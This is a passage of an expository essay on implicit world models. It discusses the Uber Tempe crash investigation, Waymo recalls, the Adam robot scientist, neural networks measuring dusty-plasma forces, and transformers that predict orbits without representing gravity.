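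These results are consistent with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, even though the networks performed almost perfectly with a badly wrong map. The theorem applies to agents that are competent at many goals, and choosing legal turns on ordinary trips is a single, narrow task. In a fixed street map, every transition has a probability of 0 or 1, because a turn either leads to a junction or it doesn't, so the theorem's error bound is zero for any failure rate below 1. An agent that is wrong about a street must therefore fail completely at some of the theorem's either-or goals. The detours exposed failures of roughly this kind.

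The taxi experiment isn't a strict test of the theorem, because the networks' only goals were destinations, and Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the map from generated routes instead of either-or choices. It does show that a high score on one task can be misleading evidence that a network contains a model.

### One task or many

Suppose the delivery robot's floor has 40 junctions and 60 corridors. If the robot only ever goes from the mailroom to one desk, it can store a list of perhaps a dozen turns. A robot that has to travel from any junction to any other needs 1,560 lists, one for each trip. If any one corridor might also be closed, there are 93,600 combinations of trip and closure. A map of the 60 corridors covers all of them. As the number of tasks grows, memorising routes soon takes more space than recording how the building is connected.

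The work on value equivalence reached a similar conclusion by starting with a model and working out which tasks it could be used for. Richens and colleagues instead start with an agent that can already do the tasks and show that its policy contains the model.

Brooks can therefore be right about some agents, and Richens and colleagues about others. A robot with one job and frequent sensor readings can rely on reflexes, but an agent that can pursue any goal that takes many steps in its environment needs a model, even if its designers didn't intend it to have one.

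However, real agents are unlikely to meet the theorem's standard for every task they might face, because nobody can learn an exact model of even an office building. Richens and colleagues conclude that where people can't feasibly learn how an environment behaves, no agent can be guaranteed to handle long tasks, and agents will have to keep learning as they act. Until an agent has learned enough, its implicit model will have gaps that ordinary tasks may not reveal. For example, the robot with a dozen stored turns would deliver every parcel correctly until someone locked a corridor on its route.

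## A fatal crash and a feature the model lacked

By March 2018, test cars from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had driven an 11-mile loop through Tempe, Arizona, about 50,000 times. On the evening of 18 March, one of them hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software didn't account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

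The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a US federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) examines the software's predictions, its braking rules and the human supervision separately, and finds serious faults in all three.

### How the software predicted movement

The car was a modified Volvo with radars, cameras and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its past positions and a goal typical of its class. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, the goal was usually to continue along that lane.

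The software assigned no goal to objects it classed as "other". It treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, though it could predict that one would cross if it measured the person's movement for long enough. But whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's past positions and began measuring again.

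| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
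| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, every path it predicted for her stayed outside the car's lane. It then planned to steer around her, but 0.3 seconds later she was too far into the lane for that to work.

Her past positions would have been enough to predict the collision, without knowing what she was or why she was crossing. The NTSB's measurements put her about 10 feet from the central reservation when the radar detected her and about 20 feet from it 1.7 seconds later, so she was moving at roughly 5.8 feet a second. At that speed, she would be a little over 42 feet from the reservation when the car arrived, which was inside the car's lane, about 33 to 47 feet from the reservation.

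### The delay before braking

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software identified an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. It then held off braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently. During the delay, the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over, but the operator received no alert about the emergency.

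After the delay, the software would only brake as hard as its limits allowed if that could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Removing the delay alone would probably have made little difference. Judging from the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres away when the delay began. Under Uber's limits, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum force allowed, so braking at once would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph. With the faster build-up of 20 m/s³ that Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph.

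The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during automated driving because Uber's and Volvo's radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

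### The operator

Uber relied on the person in the driver's seat to handle emergencies. Her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start reacting in time to prevent the crash.

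The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators as contributing factors. It also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. About five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one. Supervisors rarely checked videos from the cameras facing the operators, although research shows that people monitor automation less well when it seldom fails. A model that works on nearly every trip can therefore make operators less attentive on the trips when it fails and they need to step in.

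### Wrong numbers and missing categories

Suppose the software had expected people to cross anywhere, but had assumed an average speed of 1.2 metres a second when the true average was 1.4. Most people would be slightly ahead of their predicted positions. With data from enough crossings, engineers could measure the error and correct the assumed speed, much as Swift's team corrected its drone simulator.

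A missing category is harder to correct, because a program that chooses from a fixed list of explanations can only shift its confidence among them. Bayes' rule shows why:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / P(d)

Here h is an explanation and d is the data. If P(h) starts at zero, it stays at zero whatever the data are. Suppose each sighting of sideways movement is ten times as likely if someone is crossing the road as if they are cycling along it. If crossing starts with a probability of one in a thousand, three independent sightings make the two explanations about equally likely, and five make crossing 100 times as likely. If crossing isn't on the list of explanations, its probability is zero and no number of sightings can raise it. Uber's software didn't necessarily use Bayes' rule, but leaving a goal off its list had a similar effect.

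More driving may not reveal the gap. In 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, Uber's cars never hit a pedestrian. When an event hasn't happened in n independent trips, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate is about 3/n. For 50,000 trips, that is about one in 17,000, so even a clean record on the Tempe loop couldn't have ruled out a fatal fault that appeared once in 20,000 trips. Attentive operators may also have stepped in on some of those trips before a bad prediction caused harm.

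The software's reset made the gap even harder to detect. At 5.2 seconds before impact, it predicted that the woman would stay where she was. She kept walking, which should have counted against the prediction, but when the software next reclassified her, it treated her as a new object with no history of movement.

Uber's staff knew that pedestrians jaywalk, although the company had left this out of its software. Operators told investigators that they encountered jaywalkers while supervising the cars, and their training included motorised dummies that simulated people crossing.

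### Designing for the unknown

Uber's software already had a class for unknown objects, but its default was dangerous because it treated an object as stationary when it couldn't predict the object's path. A more cautious default would allow for an unknown object moving in any direction at up to, say, 2 metres a second. When the lidar first classed the woman as "other", she was roughly 6.4 metres from the car's lane, so at that speed she could have reached it in 3.2 seconds. The car was 5.2 seconds away and would have had time to slow down gently.

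This rule would also slow the car for every signpost and plastic bag near the road, and Uber had added the braking delay because of false alarms like these. But a false alarm does much less harm five seconds before a possible collision, when the car can ease off the accelerator, than one second before, when it has to brake hard.

Designers can also have the software monitor its own prediction errors. It could compare each object's position with the one predicted a second earlier, regardless of the object's class, and slow the car if the difference was too large. Repeated changes of class could trigger the same response. The Delft drone checked its accelerometer in a similar way, but it rejected the surprising measurement and kept the model's prediction, which would be the wrong response when a pedestrian isn't where the model predicted.

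After the crash, Uber added crossing outside a crosswalk to the list of possible goals and made the software keep an object's past positions when its class changed. It also removed the braking delay, let the software brake hard even when braking could only soften a collision, and found a way to keep Volvo's emergency braking on. In Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped in time. Because the simulation covered only that crash, it couldn't reveal other features the model might lack.

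Engineers can look for other gaps by combining features systematically. Five kinds of road user, four things they might be carrying or pushing, four places to cross and three levels of light make 240 combinations, few enough to simulate them all. These would include a pedestrian pushing a bicycle between crosswalks at night only if someone had listed each of those features.

### Generated driving scenes

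Learned simulators can generate scenes that no test car has recorded. Waymo (2026), Alphabet's robotaxi company, describes a simulator built on Genie 3, a DeepMind model that generates worlds from text. Genie 3 learned from a wide range of videos, so the simulator can produce a tornado or an elephant on the road even if Waymo's cars have never encountered one. Waymo trained the model further to generate lidar readings as well as camera images.

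Engineers using Waymo's simulator can describe the weather or the whole scene in words, or rearrange the road, the traffic lights and the other road users. They can also change what the car did on a recorded drive, for example to find out whether it could safely have kept going where it had yielded. The simulator generates the views that no camera captured on the original drive. Simulators that only reconstruct a recorded scene lack those views, so they break down when the new route is too different.

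The simulator may fill in details that look right but are wrong. Waymo shows many examples but gives no measurements of how closely the generated scenes match real ones, or of how much they improve the car's driving. The simulator's broad training extends the range of scenes a team can test, but the team still has to come up with the scenes, such as one with an elephant, and decide what the car should do in each.

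One of Waymo's examples, published in February 2026, was a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The software evidently had some way to represent floods, but it responded to this one wrongly. A scene in a quiet cul-de-sac wouldn't necessarily expose a fault that appears on faster roads.

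Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. While it worked on a permanent fix, it used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. The TCV team had taken a similar approach by penalising its policy for entering plasma states that the simulator handled badly.

### The school bus recall

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them. Waymo explains the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had a rule to move out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. The rule had caused no such problem until August, when Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions,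 the software sometimes calculated that the waiting car was blocking the bus, so it moved the car on.

The model therefore had a category for school buses. The fault came from a change in one part of the software that triggered an old rule in the wrong situation. Testing the new predictions only for accuracy might not have revealed the fault, because the harm depended on how the rest of the software used them.

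Waymo's monitoring identified an incident on 22 September, and in October its engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles to prioritize staying stopped for the bus. It knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) quotes the company's chief safety officer as saying that its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. Even if that is right, injury figures couldn't have revealed this fault, because it hadn't yet injured anyone.

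The update may not have solved the problem. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 incidents, five of them after Waymo wrote on 5 November to reassure it about software updates. Cars that didn't yet have the new software may explain some of those five, but not the incidents on 12 and 14 January 2026 that the NTSB is investigating. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after the date of the remedy. If the inquiry confirms this, the cause Waymo found was probably not the only one.

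Something similar happened with freeway construction zones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes six events in April in which its cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix, and seven cars that entered closed lanes near San Francisco on 18 May. The software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave more weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo updated the software in June and resumed freeway driving. By November, California had barred its cars from freeways after further incidents, and Waymo had stopped using freeways nationwide and filed another recall, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

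Waymo filed a separate recall at the same time, after a collision. The car had followed a police officer's directions, but then something briefly hid the officer from view. If the car started moving because the officer was no longer visible, the fault resembled the one in Tempe, where the software discarded information that still mattered.

### Which features matter

Designers can't list every relevant feature in advance, but they can test the ones they think of. A feature matters if changing it alone changes what the agent should do. For example, retracting the school bus's stop arm and switching off its lights changes whether the agent should stop, but repainting the bus company's name doesn't. A simulator can run thousands of these comparisons, but only for features it represents.

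Other people often know about features that the model's designers left out. Uber could have compared its software's list of goals with its own training course for operators. Traffic laws and reports from bus drivers could also reveal missing features, and checking them is far easier than waiting for a rare event to turn up in the driving data.

Developers can also estimate how much is still missing without knowing what it is. A method named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing counts the types of event that have occurred only once. If a fleet has logged 10,000 unusual events, and 200 of them are the only example of their type, the next one has about a 2% chance (200/10,000) of being a new type. The estimate assumes that future driving will resemble past driving, so it is of little use in a new city. It also requires someone to sort the events into types, which is impossible if the log records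 them all as "other".

As long as that chance isn't negligible, designers can limit the harm an unknown feature could do. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it used a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, put two people in each car and kept the speed to 25 mph. A car braking at 7 m/s² needs about 9 metres to stop from 25 mph, compared with about 29 metres from the 45 mph that Uber had allowed in Tempe.

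## When correcting a model teaches us about the world

When Uber's engineers updated their software to account for jaywalking after the Tempe crash, they corrected a model without learning anything new, since the company's operators already knew that people jaywalk. Sometimes, though, nobody knows what a model lacks, and whoever corrects it makes a discovery. The clue to what is missing is often a residual, the difference between an observation and the model's prediction.

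### Uranus and Mercury

In 1821, the French astronomer Alexis Bouvard published tables of the future positions of Uranus. He had used Newton's law of gravitation and allowed for the pull of Jupiter and Saturn, but Uranus soon strayed from his tables. By the mid-1840s, the error was about two arcminutes, or a fifteenth of the Moon's apparent width. Urbain Le Verrier in Paris and John Couch Adams in Cambridge each assumed that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course, and worked backwards from the errors to calculate its position. On 23 September 1846, Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory searched near the position Le Verrier had predicted and found Neptune less than a degree away.

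Le Verrier later found a residual in the orbit of Mercury. The orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns, so its closest point to the Sun moves by about 575 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). The pull of the other planets accounts for about 532 of these, which leaves 43 unexplained. Le Verrier's own figure was 38. He again proposed an unseen planet, this time between Mercury and the Sun. Astronomers named it Vulcan and searched for it for decades. Several thought they had seen it, but it doesn't exist.

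In 1894, the American astronomer Asaph Hall tried changing Newton's law of gravity instead. Newton's law says that gravity weakens with distance to the power of exactly 2. If the power is 2 + δ, an orbit turns by about πδ radians on each revolution. Hall's value for δ was 0.00000016, which gives 0.104 arcseconds per revolution. Mercury goes round the Sun 415 times a century, so its orbit would turn by 43 arcseconds in that time. But the law would have to hold for the Moon too. The Moon goes round the Earth about 1,337 times a century, so its orbit would turn by an extra 139 arcseconds. In 1903, Ernest Brown's calculations of the Moon's motion ruled that out.

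Albert Einstein explained the residual in 1915 with general relativity, in which an orbit turns on each revolution by an extra

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

Here G is the gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass, c is the speed of light and a is half the length of the ellipse. The eccentricity, e, is 0 for a circle and close to 1 for a long, thin ellipse. For Mercury, the formula gives 43 arcseconds a century, and it contains no number that Einstein could have adjusted to get that result.

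Le Verrier reasoned in the same way both times and was right once. A residual is evidence that a model is missing something, but it doesn't identify what. Sometimes a model can be corrected well enough without knowing. Swift's designers added measured errors back to their simulator without explaining them, and an astronomer could likewise have added 43 arcseconds a century to the tables for Mercury. That would have made the tables accurate without teaching anyone about gravity.

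### A robot that fills gaps in a model of yeast

Yeast makes most of what it needs from sugar and a few other nutrients, through a network of chemical reactions. Genes encode the enzymes that drive these reactions. Biologists call some of them orphan enzymes, because they know the reaction happens but not which gene encodes the enzyme.

In 2009, Ross King and colleagues reported that a robot named Adam had identified genes for several of them. Adam consists of a freezer of yeast strains, incubators, robot arms and software that decides which experiments to run. The 2026 review *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* describes it as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously through cycles of hypothesis and experiment.

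Adam's model of yeast is written as logical statements and covers about 1,200 genes and 800 chemicals. King's team started from an existing map of yeast metabolism, according to *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*. The software can deduce from the model how removing a gene should affect growth on a given set of nutrients. An orphan enzyme appears in the model as a reaction with no gene attached.

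To fill such a gap, Adam takes known genes for the same enzyme from a database covering many organisms and searches yeast for similar sequences. The matches are only candidates, because similar genes often do different jobs.

Adam tests a candidate gene using a yeast strain with that gene deleted. Suppose gene G encodes an enzyme that yeast needs to make chemical M. Adding M to the food should then help the strain without G more than normal yeast. If G has nothing to do with M, the extra M should affect both strains similarly.

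With several candidates, the order of the tests affects the cost. *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design* describes earlier work on the reactions that make one family of amino acids, which aimed to minimise the total cost of finding all the genes. For example, suppose that exactly one of three genes is correct, with a probability of 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C. Testing A costs £10, testing B costs £2, and testing C costs more than either. If every test gives a clear answer, testing A is the most informative, giving 1 bit of information on average compared with 0.88 for B. But the robot would still need to test B half the time, so starting with A costs 10 + 0.5 × 2 = £11 on average. Starting with B costs 2 + 0.7 × 10 = £9 on average, so the robot should test B first. If B is wrong, the probability of A rises to 0.5 / 0.7, or 0.71, and that of C to 0.29.

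Real growth experiments are much less clear-cut than this. Several yeast genes can do overlapping jobs, so deleting one may barely slow the yeast's growth, which is partly why these genes had stayed unidentified for so long. Adam could start more than a thousand experiments a day and measured the cloudiness of each culture at least every half hour for up to five days. The study produced 6.6 million measurements, forming 26,495 growth curves.

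### How new were Adam's results?

Adam tested 20 hypotheses about genes for 13 orphan enzymes. For each hypothesis, software tried to distinguish yeast without the gene from normal yeast by their responses to added chemicals. King and colleagues calculated the probability that the software would do as well with randomly labelled samples. That probability was below 5% for 18 of the 20 hypotheses.

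The team then searched the scientific literature and found strong existing evidence for six of the 20 genes. Adam had treated their enzymes as orphans only because its database was incomplete. These six served as an accidental check on the method, and Adam's experiments supported five of them and missed one. The search also found evidence against another of the 18 positive results, which leaves 12 new findings.

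Twenty tests at the 5% level would produce one false positive on average even if every hypothesis were wrong. Eight of the 12 findings also pass a stricter limit of 0.25%, which accounts for the number of tests. Growth is indirect evidence, so King and colleagues purified the proteins from three genes that Adam had linked to a single enzyme, which yeast uses to make the amino acid lysine. All three proteins catalyzed the reaction. One of those genes was among the six already known, so the direct test confirmed two of the 12. One of the two had the weakest statistical support of the 12, at 3.3%, which is mildly encouraging for the rest.

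King and colleagues anticipated the objection that Adam had originated nothing, because its programmers had built the answers into how they set up the problem. They accepted that the discoveries were modest but didn't think them trivial, since biologists had puzzled over the lysine enzyme for 50 years. Both sides seem partly right. Nobody knew which genes belonged in the gaps, but people had already decided that a gene would fill each one. Adam could not have found a reaction missing altogether from its model, for the same reason that Uber's software couldn't predict a goal that wasn't on its list.

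The least expected result came from reusing Adam's data. Most of the strains with a deleted gene had a slightly higher maximum growth rate than normal yeast, although biologists commonly assumed that normal yeast grows about as fast as yeast can. King's team had the idea of comparing the growth rates Adam had measured.

Adam's successor, Eve, searched for drugs. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* treats Eve as the main ancestor of self-driving laboratories, in which the results of each set of experiments determine the next. Such a laboratory can find a better drug or material without explaining why it is better. The review, from August 2026, adds that newer systems increasingly combine this kind of search with explicit reasoning about hypotheses. A laboratory would need that combination to revise a model of how something works, as Adam did, and not just improve a drug or material.

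### Forces between grains of dust

A dusty plasma is a plasma with specks of dust floating in it, as in Saturn's rings and just above the Moon's surface. The grains pick up charge and push on one another, but the plasma between them alters the force, and physicists had only rough formulas for the result. In *Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas*, Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2023) used neural networks to measure the forces. The journal PNAS published the work in 2025.

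The team floated 9 to 18 plastic grains, each about a hundredth of a millimetre across, in a chamber of thin argon. A moving sheet of laser light and a fast camera recorded the position of every grain 200 times a second. Ions stream down past the grains at more than 2 km a second and leave a wake beneath each one. A lower grain can be in an upper grain's wake, but not the other way round, so the forces they exert on each other need not be equal and opposite.

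Yu and colleagues assumed that each grain's horizontal acceleration has three causes:

a_i = Σ f_ij + e_i − γ_i v_i

Here f_ij is the force that grain j exerts on grain i, and it is summed over all the other grains. The term e_i is the force from the surroundings, and the last term is drag, proportional to the grain's velocity v_i. Each force is divided by the grain's mass.

A separate neural network estimates each part. The one for f_ij receives the horizontal distance between two grains, their heights and their sizes. The one for e_i receives a single grain's position and size, and the one for γ_i receives only the size. The team hadn't measured the sizes beforehand, so it used each grain's average height instead, because heavier grains float lower. If all three networks had the same inputs, a push from a neighbour could be counted in the term for the surroundings, and the total would still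 be correct.

The networks learn by matching the measured acceleration, which is hard to get from a list of positions. Acceleration is the rate of change of a rate of change, so small errors in position become large ones. Yu and colleagues avoided this by averaging over a short window with a smooth weight w that falls to zero, along with its slope, at both ends. Integrating by parts twice gives

∫ x″ w dt = ∫ x w″ dt

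The left side is the average acceleration they wanted. The right side needs only the measured position x and the second derivative of w, which they knew exactly.

They split each recording into ten parts, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had been the test set. The average R², the share of the variation in acceleration that the model accounts for, ranged from 0.991 to 0.996 across the five experiments.

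Yu and colleagues point out that a high R² shows only that the sum of the forces is right, because errors in two terms could cancel. They therefore worked out each grain's mass in two ways. The first used drag. In argon at a pressure of 1 pascal, a drag coefficient of 0.95 per second implies a grain 12.8 thousandths of a millimetre across, which weighs about 1.66 billionths of a gram at the density of the plastic. The second used the forces between grains. Two grains at the same height push each other equally hard, so if one accelerates 2.6 times as much as the other, the other must have 2.6 times its mass. The two sets of masses agreed with each other and with the sizes of the grains under a microscope.

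### What the theory had wrong

According to the simplest theory, a grain's charge is proportional to its radius, and therefore to the cube root of its mass. Yu and colleagues found that the charge rose with mass to a power between 0.30 and 0.80, depending on the gas pressure. Doubling a grain's diameter multiplies its mass by eight. Under the theory, this would double its charge, but with a power of 0.80 the charge increases by a factor of 5.3.

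The team also corrected an assumption about how the force fades with distance. The usual formula for two grains at the same height is

F = (A/ρ)(1/ρ + 1/λ) e^(−ρ/λ)

where ρ is the distance between them, A depends on their charges, and λ is the screening length, which sets how quickly the plasma hides one grain from another. Physicists usually assume that λ depends only on the plasma. To fit the forces, the team had to let it vary with the size of the grains, by a factor of almost three between small and large pairs.

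The networks also measured the uneven forces that the wakes cause. For two nearly identical grains at different heights, the push on the upper one was about twice that on the lower one at the shortest distance. With a larger gap in height, the upper grain attracted the lower one while the lower one still repelled the upper. Some physicists had expected this, but nobody had described it precisely.

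Even after these corrections, with the best λ, the formula differs systematically from the networks' forces because the real interaction includes the wakes. Yu and colleagues therefore warn that the fitted charge and screening length need careful interpretation. Some of the variation in λ may come from fitting the data with a formula of the wrong form, in which case a better formula might not need that variation.

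Emory University's *AI Reveals Unexpected New Physics in Dusty Plasma* (2025) reports that the four researchers met weekly for more than a year to design the networks, which are fairly simple and run on a desktop computer. It adds that physicists still had to interpret and check the results. The research paper won one of the six Cozzarelli Prizes that PNAS awards each year, according to Emory University's *Emory scientists receive Cozzarelli Prize for discovery of new physics* (2026).

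### Accurate orbits without gravity

Keyon Vafa, who had studied the networks trained on taxi routes, ran a similar test on planets. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position, using 10 million sequences of planetary positions, each from a simulated solar system. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems it hadn't seen.

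The team then trained the network further on a few correct examples to predict the gravitational force on a planet. If the network had already represented gravity in some form, a few examples should have been enough. In a simulation of our solar system, it received 1% of the true forces and predicted the rest poorly.

To find out what law the predictions followed, Vafa and colleagues repeated the exercise with 10,000 solar systems and applied symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the search returned F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which distance has no effect, and for another it returned F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Each of the five samples gave a different formula, and none made physical sense. When the team used a model that received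 the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

That comparison was a somewhat unfair test of the transformer. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but that mass has almost no effect on the planet's path around a much heavier sun, so the transformer could hardly have inferred it from the path.

The network also had little need to learn about gravity to fit its training data. Vafa and colleagues left out the pulls between planets because those pulls are small, and without them every orbit is a fixed ellipse. Johannes Kepler described such ellipses in the 17th century without being able to explain them. Anyone who knows the ellipse can predict the orbit, with no residual error left for a law of force to explain. The deviations of Uranus from Bouvard's tables, which led astronomers to look for Neptune, would not occur in these simulations.

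We would expect this kind of result from value equivalence, since a model needs to capture only what its task depends on. The team found the same thing in Othello, a board game in which players place discs and turn over their opponent's. They took networks that had learned to predict legal moves and trained them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards were often wrong, but they frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real ones.

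### Two positions or a hundred

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause of the failure in the network's design. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own random initial code, so nothing in the untrained network marked bin 3,000 as closer to bin 3,001 than to bin 6,000. Training only partly fixed this. In the trained codes, a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds of points. A network can't compute a force that depends on distance if its codes don't preserve distances.

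Liu and colleagues trained their own transformers on the plain coordinates of a single planet orbiting a fixed sun. At first, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off. Adding noise to the positions during training taught the network to recover from such errors, much as Swift's policy learned to fly with imperfect estimates of its position.

The network still didn't learn Newton's law when it received the last 100 positions. Probes of its internal activity recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) but the force only roughly (about 0.9). When the network received just the last two positions, the probes recovered the force almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse only roughly (about 0.9).

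The reason is visible in the equation of motion. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) = 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − (GM r(t) / |r(t)|³) Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's path in a straight line at the same speed. The last term is the effect of gravity, which bends the path towards the sun. A network given 100 positions can extend the curve they lie on, but two positions don't show a curve, so a network given only two has to compute the bend.

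The network with 100 positions made better predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. But it represented gravity less well than the other network did, so accuracy can be a poor guide to how well a model explains the world, as well as to how useful it is.

This is far from a machine discovering gravity. Liu and colleagues tried two positions because they knew that Newton's law needs only two. They also acknowledge that a probe finds only what researchers already know to look for, and that the network never produces an equation.

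*Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), by Lemos and colleagues, describes how a model with physics built in helped recover Newton's law of gravitation from 30 years of data on the motion of the Sun, the planets and the large moons. The model is a graph neural network that represents each body as a point and each pair of bodies as a link. As Vafa and colleagues note, its design imposes Newton's laws of motion, so the network had to learn only the masses and the force between each pair. The researchers then used symbolic regression to find a formula for the learned force, which gave them the law of gravitation. They consider it impractical to search for the formula in the raw data, and training the network first made the problem much smaller.

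Starting with Newton's laws of motion was a lot of help, and the team knew what answer to expect. But the dusty-plasma study used much the same approach, with separate networks for separate forces and a formula fitted afterwards, to study forces that nobody had measured precisely.

### When better prediction becomes understanding

The successful cases produced statements that other people could use. Adam's results identify a gene and an enzyme, so a biologist who has never seen Adam can purify the protein and check. The dusty plasma networks give each force separately, so physicists could compare one of the forces with an old formula and see where the formula failed. Vafa's transformer, by contrast, predicts orbits using 109 million numbers, none of which can be read off as the strength of gravity. A clear statement can still be wrong, though. Le Verrier described Vulcan clearly enough for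 astronomers to search for it, but the planet doesn't exist, and the formula cos(cos(2.19m₁)) is short but incorrect.

Changing something and seeing what happens also helps. In wild yeast, a gene and fast growth might occur together for many reasons, but if deleting the gene slows growth and adding one particular chemical restores it, few explanations are left. The dusty-plasma team ran experiments at three gas pressures and found that the link between charge and mass varies with pressure. The transformers in the orbit experiments, by contrast, had only recordings to learn from. But interventions can't be essential, because astronomers found Neptune and explained Mercury's orbit without intervening.

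Those astronomers relied instead on predictions about things that had not been used to build the theory. They could see Neptune through a telescope but not Vulcan, and Hall's law failed to predict the Moon's motion correctly. General relativity also predicted that light passing the edge of the Sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds, twice as much as under Newton's theory, and measurements during the 1919 solar eclipse were closer to general relativity's figure.

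By this standard, an R² of 0.9999 on new solar systems is weak evidence of understanding, because the program that generated the training data also generated these systems, and an ellipse fits every orbit in them. The tests on held-out parts of the dusty-plasma recordings have a similar weakness because they use the same grains in the same chamber. The agreement between the two sets of masses is better evidence, because the team never trained the networks to produce it.

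A test of this kind seems to matter more than a readable formula or an intervention, which are valuable largely because they make such tests possible. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that represents forces would cope with situations unlike its training data, while one that fits ellipses would fail. Their simulation could test this. The training orbits had eccentricities of up to 0.8 and took the planet between 0.1 and 3.6 units from the sun. An orbit with an eccentricity of 0.94 and a half-length of 1.8 units stays between 0.11 and 3.49, so its distances fall within the training range, but its shape would be new to both networks. If the network with two positions has learned how gravity varies with distance, it should handle this orbit about as well as any other.
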